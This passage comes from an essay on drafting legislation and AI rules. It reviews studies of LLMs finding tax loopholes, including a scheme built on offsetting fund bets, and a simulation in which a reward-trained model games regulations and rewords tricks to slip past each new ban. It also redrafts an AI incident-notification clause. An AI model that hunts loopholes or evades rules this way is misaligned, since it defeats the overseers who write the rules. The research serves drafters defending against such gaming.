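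| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by between 72 and 95 per cent, but partly because the rewording narrowed the duty. A chatbot's recipe for bread doesn't promote torture, so it plainly satisfies the revised first rule. It may not have satisfied the original, because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who checked the rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a company's lawyer would notice one immediately. A drafter who used this method on a statute could easily turn a duty to prevent harm into a duty not to cause it.

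### Searching for loopholes

In *Shelter Check* (2022), Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek proposed using AI to find tax-saving schemes in the law so that Congress or the Treasury could shut them down first. They later tested the idea in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) on 36 known American schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. They gave two models the legal texts, the client's circumstances and the goal. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable scheme in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7.

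One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer takes the largest share of a pooled investment fund, which places two opposite bets, so one gains what the other loses. The fund closes the losing bet while she still holds the largest share, and most of the loss goes on her tax return. The other investors then put in more money, which shrinks her share, and the fund closes the winning bet in the same tax year, so most of the taxable gain goes to them. The economic substance provision might well defeat this, since the two bets cancel out, but a legislature would still want to know about it.

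Models were worse at rejecting bad schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that no expert would accept it, and three more advanced models still called between 12 and 20 potentially viable. Models have improved greatly since, but someone still has to check each result, and American tax experts often charge more than $1,000 an hour. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of the schemes, because taxpayers could use the same tool as the government to find loopholes.

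Other researchers translate the law into code first. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) encoded a selection of corporate and tax rules and generated many ways for one multinational to organise the same business. After-tax profits rose in sharp steps across these structures, whereas a neutral tax system would have left them about equal. The most profitable structures relied disproportionately on two Dutch provisions that are part of a well-known scheme called the Dutch sandwich. The researchers had chosen which laws to encode with that scheme in mind, so the study tested the method on a known loophole rather than discovering a new one.

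Encoding works less well for vague terms. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, expressed parts of the Act in formal logic and had software check them for consistency, but the experiments left out phrases such as "strictly necessary", which are the ones people will dispute. Drafters also leave some of these phrases vague on purpose, as Oxford Law Blogs (2024) notes of "gift" in tax statutes.

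Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report the most troubling results for drafters in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes, and trained a model by rewarding it for good outcomes, such as cheap travel, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61 per cent of the missing amendments, against 43 to 54 per cent for three methods that searched without training the model. For airline tickets, it suggested booking a connecting flight that costs less than the direct one, getting off at the stopover, and taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would travel on.

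Whenever the model succeeded, the system added a plain-language rule banning the trick. The model's later strategies often used the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the new rule. Raising the penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. Both results suggest that an amendment has to remove what makes a trick profitable, not just ban its latest description.

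These results come from a simulation in which another language model decided what each strategy would earn. The amendments are also public, so the trained model's training data may have included accounts of them. On rules for invented worlds, which have no history that could appear in that data, the trained model found 52 per cent of the planted loopholes, while asking an untrained model many times found 61 per cent. A ministry with a new draft could therefore start by asking an untrained model repeatedly, which is cheaper.

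### Cooperative and hostile readers

A text can pass the agreement test and still fail in a dispute. The judges in the study by He and colleagues were trying to decide whether a reply complied, whereas a company after an accident is looking for a reading it can defend. If eleven of twelve judges reject a reading, the entropy is only 0.41, but the company needs to persuade only the judge who hears the case, who may be the one who accepted it. He and colleagues designed their formula to reduce worst-case disagreement, but in their experiments they minimised the average.

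A hostile party can also change the facts so that a rule doesn't apply. Any panel would have agreed that Nvidia's H800 chip was below the export limit on link speed, so testing that rule for disagreement would have revealed no problem, even though the rule failed to keep the chip's computing power out of China.

A better test would assign each reader a client, let it propose conduct as well as interpretations, and ask a separate judge which arguments are good enough to cause trouble. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) set simulated plaintiffs and defendants against each other and found that they developed harmful tactics that the procedural rules allowed, such as sequences of document requests that ran up the other side's costs. Drafters also need to test the readers. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) designed legal puzzles to measure whether AI can find hidden flaws in law, and concluded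 that the models of the time might not do so reliably. If a reader misses flaws that the drafters planted, its failure to find others is little evidence that the text is sound.

### An incident clause, redrafted twice

Suppose a bill contains this clause: "A provider must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware that its AI system has caused serious harm."

An AI agent that orders medicines for pharmacies cancels 300 orders on a Saturday. On Sunday a patient without insulin is admitted to hospital, and her pharmacy emails the agent's maker. She stays two nights and recovers. On Monday an employee of the maker mentions "an ordering fault" in an email to a contact at the regulator, who does nothing. The maker's engineers confirm the cause on Thursday, and the maker files a report on Friday.

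| Words | The company | The patient | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "becoming aware" | It became aware on Thursday | It became aware on Sunday, from the pharmacy's email | It should have noticed 300 cancellations on Saturday |
| "caused" | The pharmacist could have restored the order | The cancellation started everything | Contributing is enough |
| "serious harm" | She recovered in two days | A missed insulin dose can kill | 300 missed orders are serious taken together |
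| "notify" | Monday's email was enough, if Friday was too late | Monday's email didn't mention a patient | Monday's email wasn't a notification, so nobody at the regulator ignored one |

The drafters might first try to remove the judgement: "A provider must file Form A within 72 hours after any employee learns that a person died or was admitted to hospital within seven days of an error by its AI system." On these facts, this wording sets the deadline on Wednesday, and the company has missed it. But a chatbot with millions of users makes errors every day, and some of those users will go into hospital within a week for unrelated reasons, so the regulator will receive many useless forms. The company can also have a contractor or another AI agent answer complaints, so that no employee learns of a death or admission. The rule also doesn't cover a patient who spends eleven hours in an emergency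 department without being admitted, or a break-in to another company's network.

The second redraft uses a standard and adds a clause against evasion: "A provider must notify the regulator within 72 hours after it, or any person or software acting for it, receives information that would lead a reasonable provider to suspect that its AI system contributed to a death or an injury needing hospital treatment, or entered a computer system without permission. A provider must not organise its work so as to avoid receiving such information. A notification is not evidence of fault."

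This wording covers the emergency department, the contractor and the break-in. It also makes hindsight a problem again, because after an injury almost any complaint looks like one that should have raised suspicion. An agent that ignores a website's terms of use may have entered "without permission", so the regulator will still receive trivial reports. The last sentence encourages companies to report early, but it also stops the patient from using the report to prove fault. The ban on avoiding information could apply to a company that moved its help desk abroad to save money, and the company would then have to explain its motives. In the United States, the broader wording is safer if it carries only civil penalties, because criminal penalties would leave it more open to lenity and vagueness challenges, but some companies will treat civil penalties as a cost of doing business.
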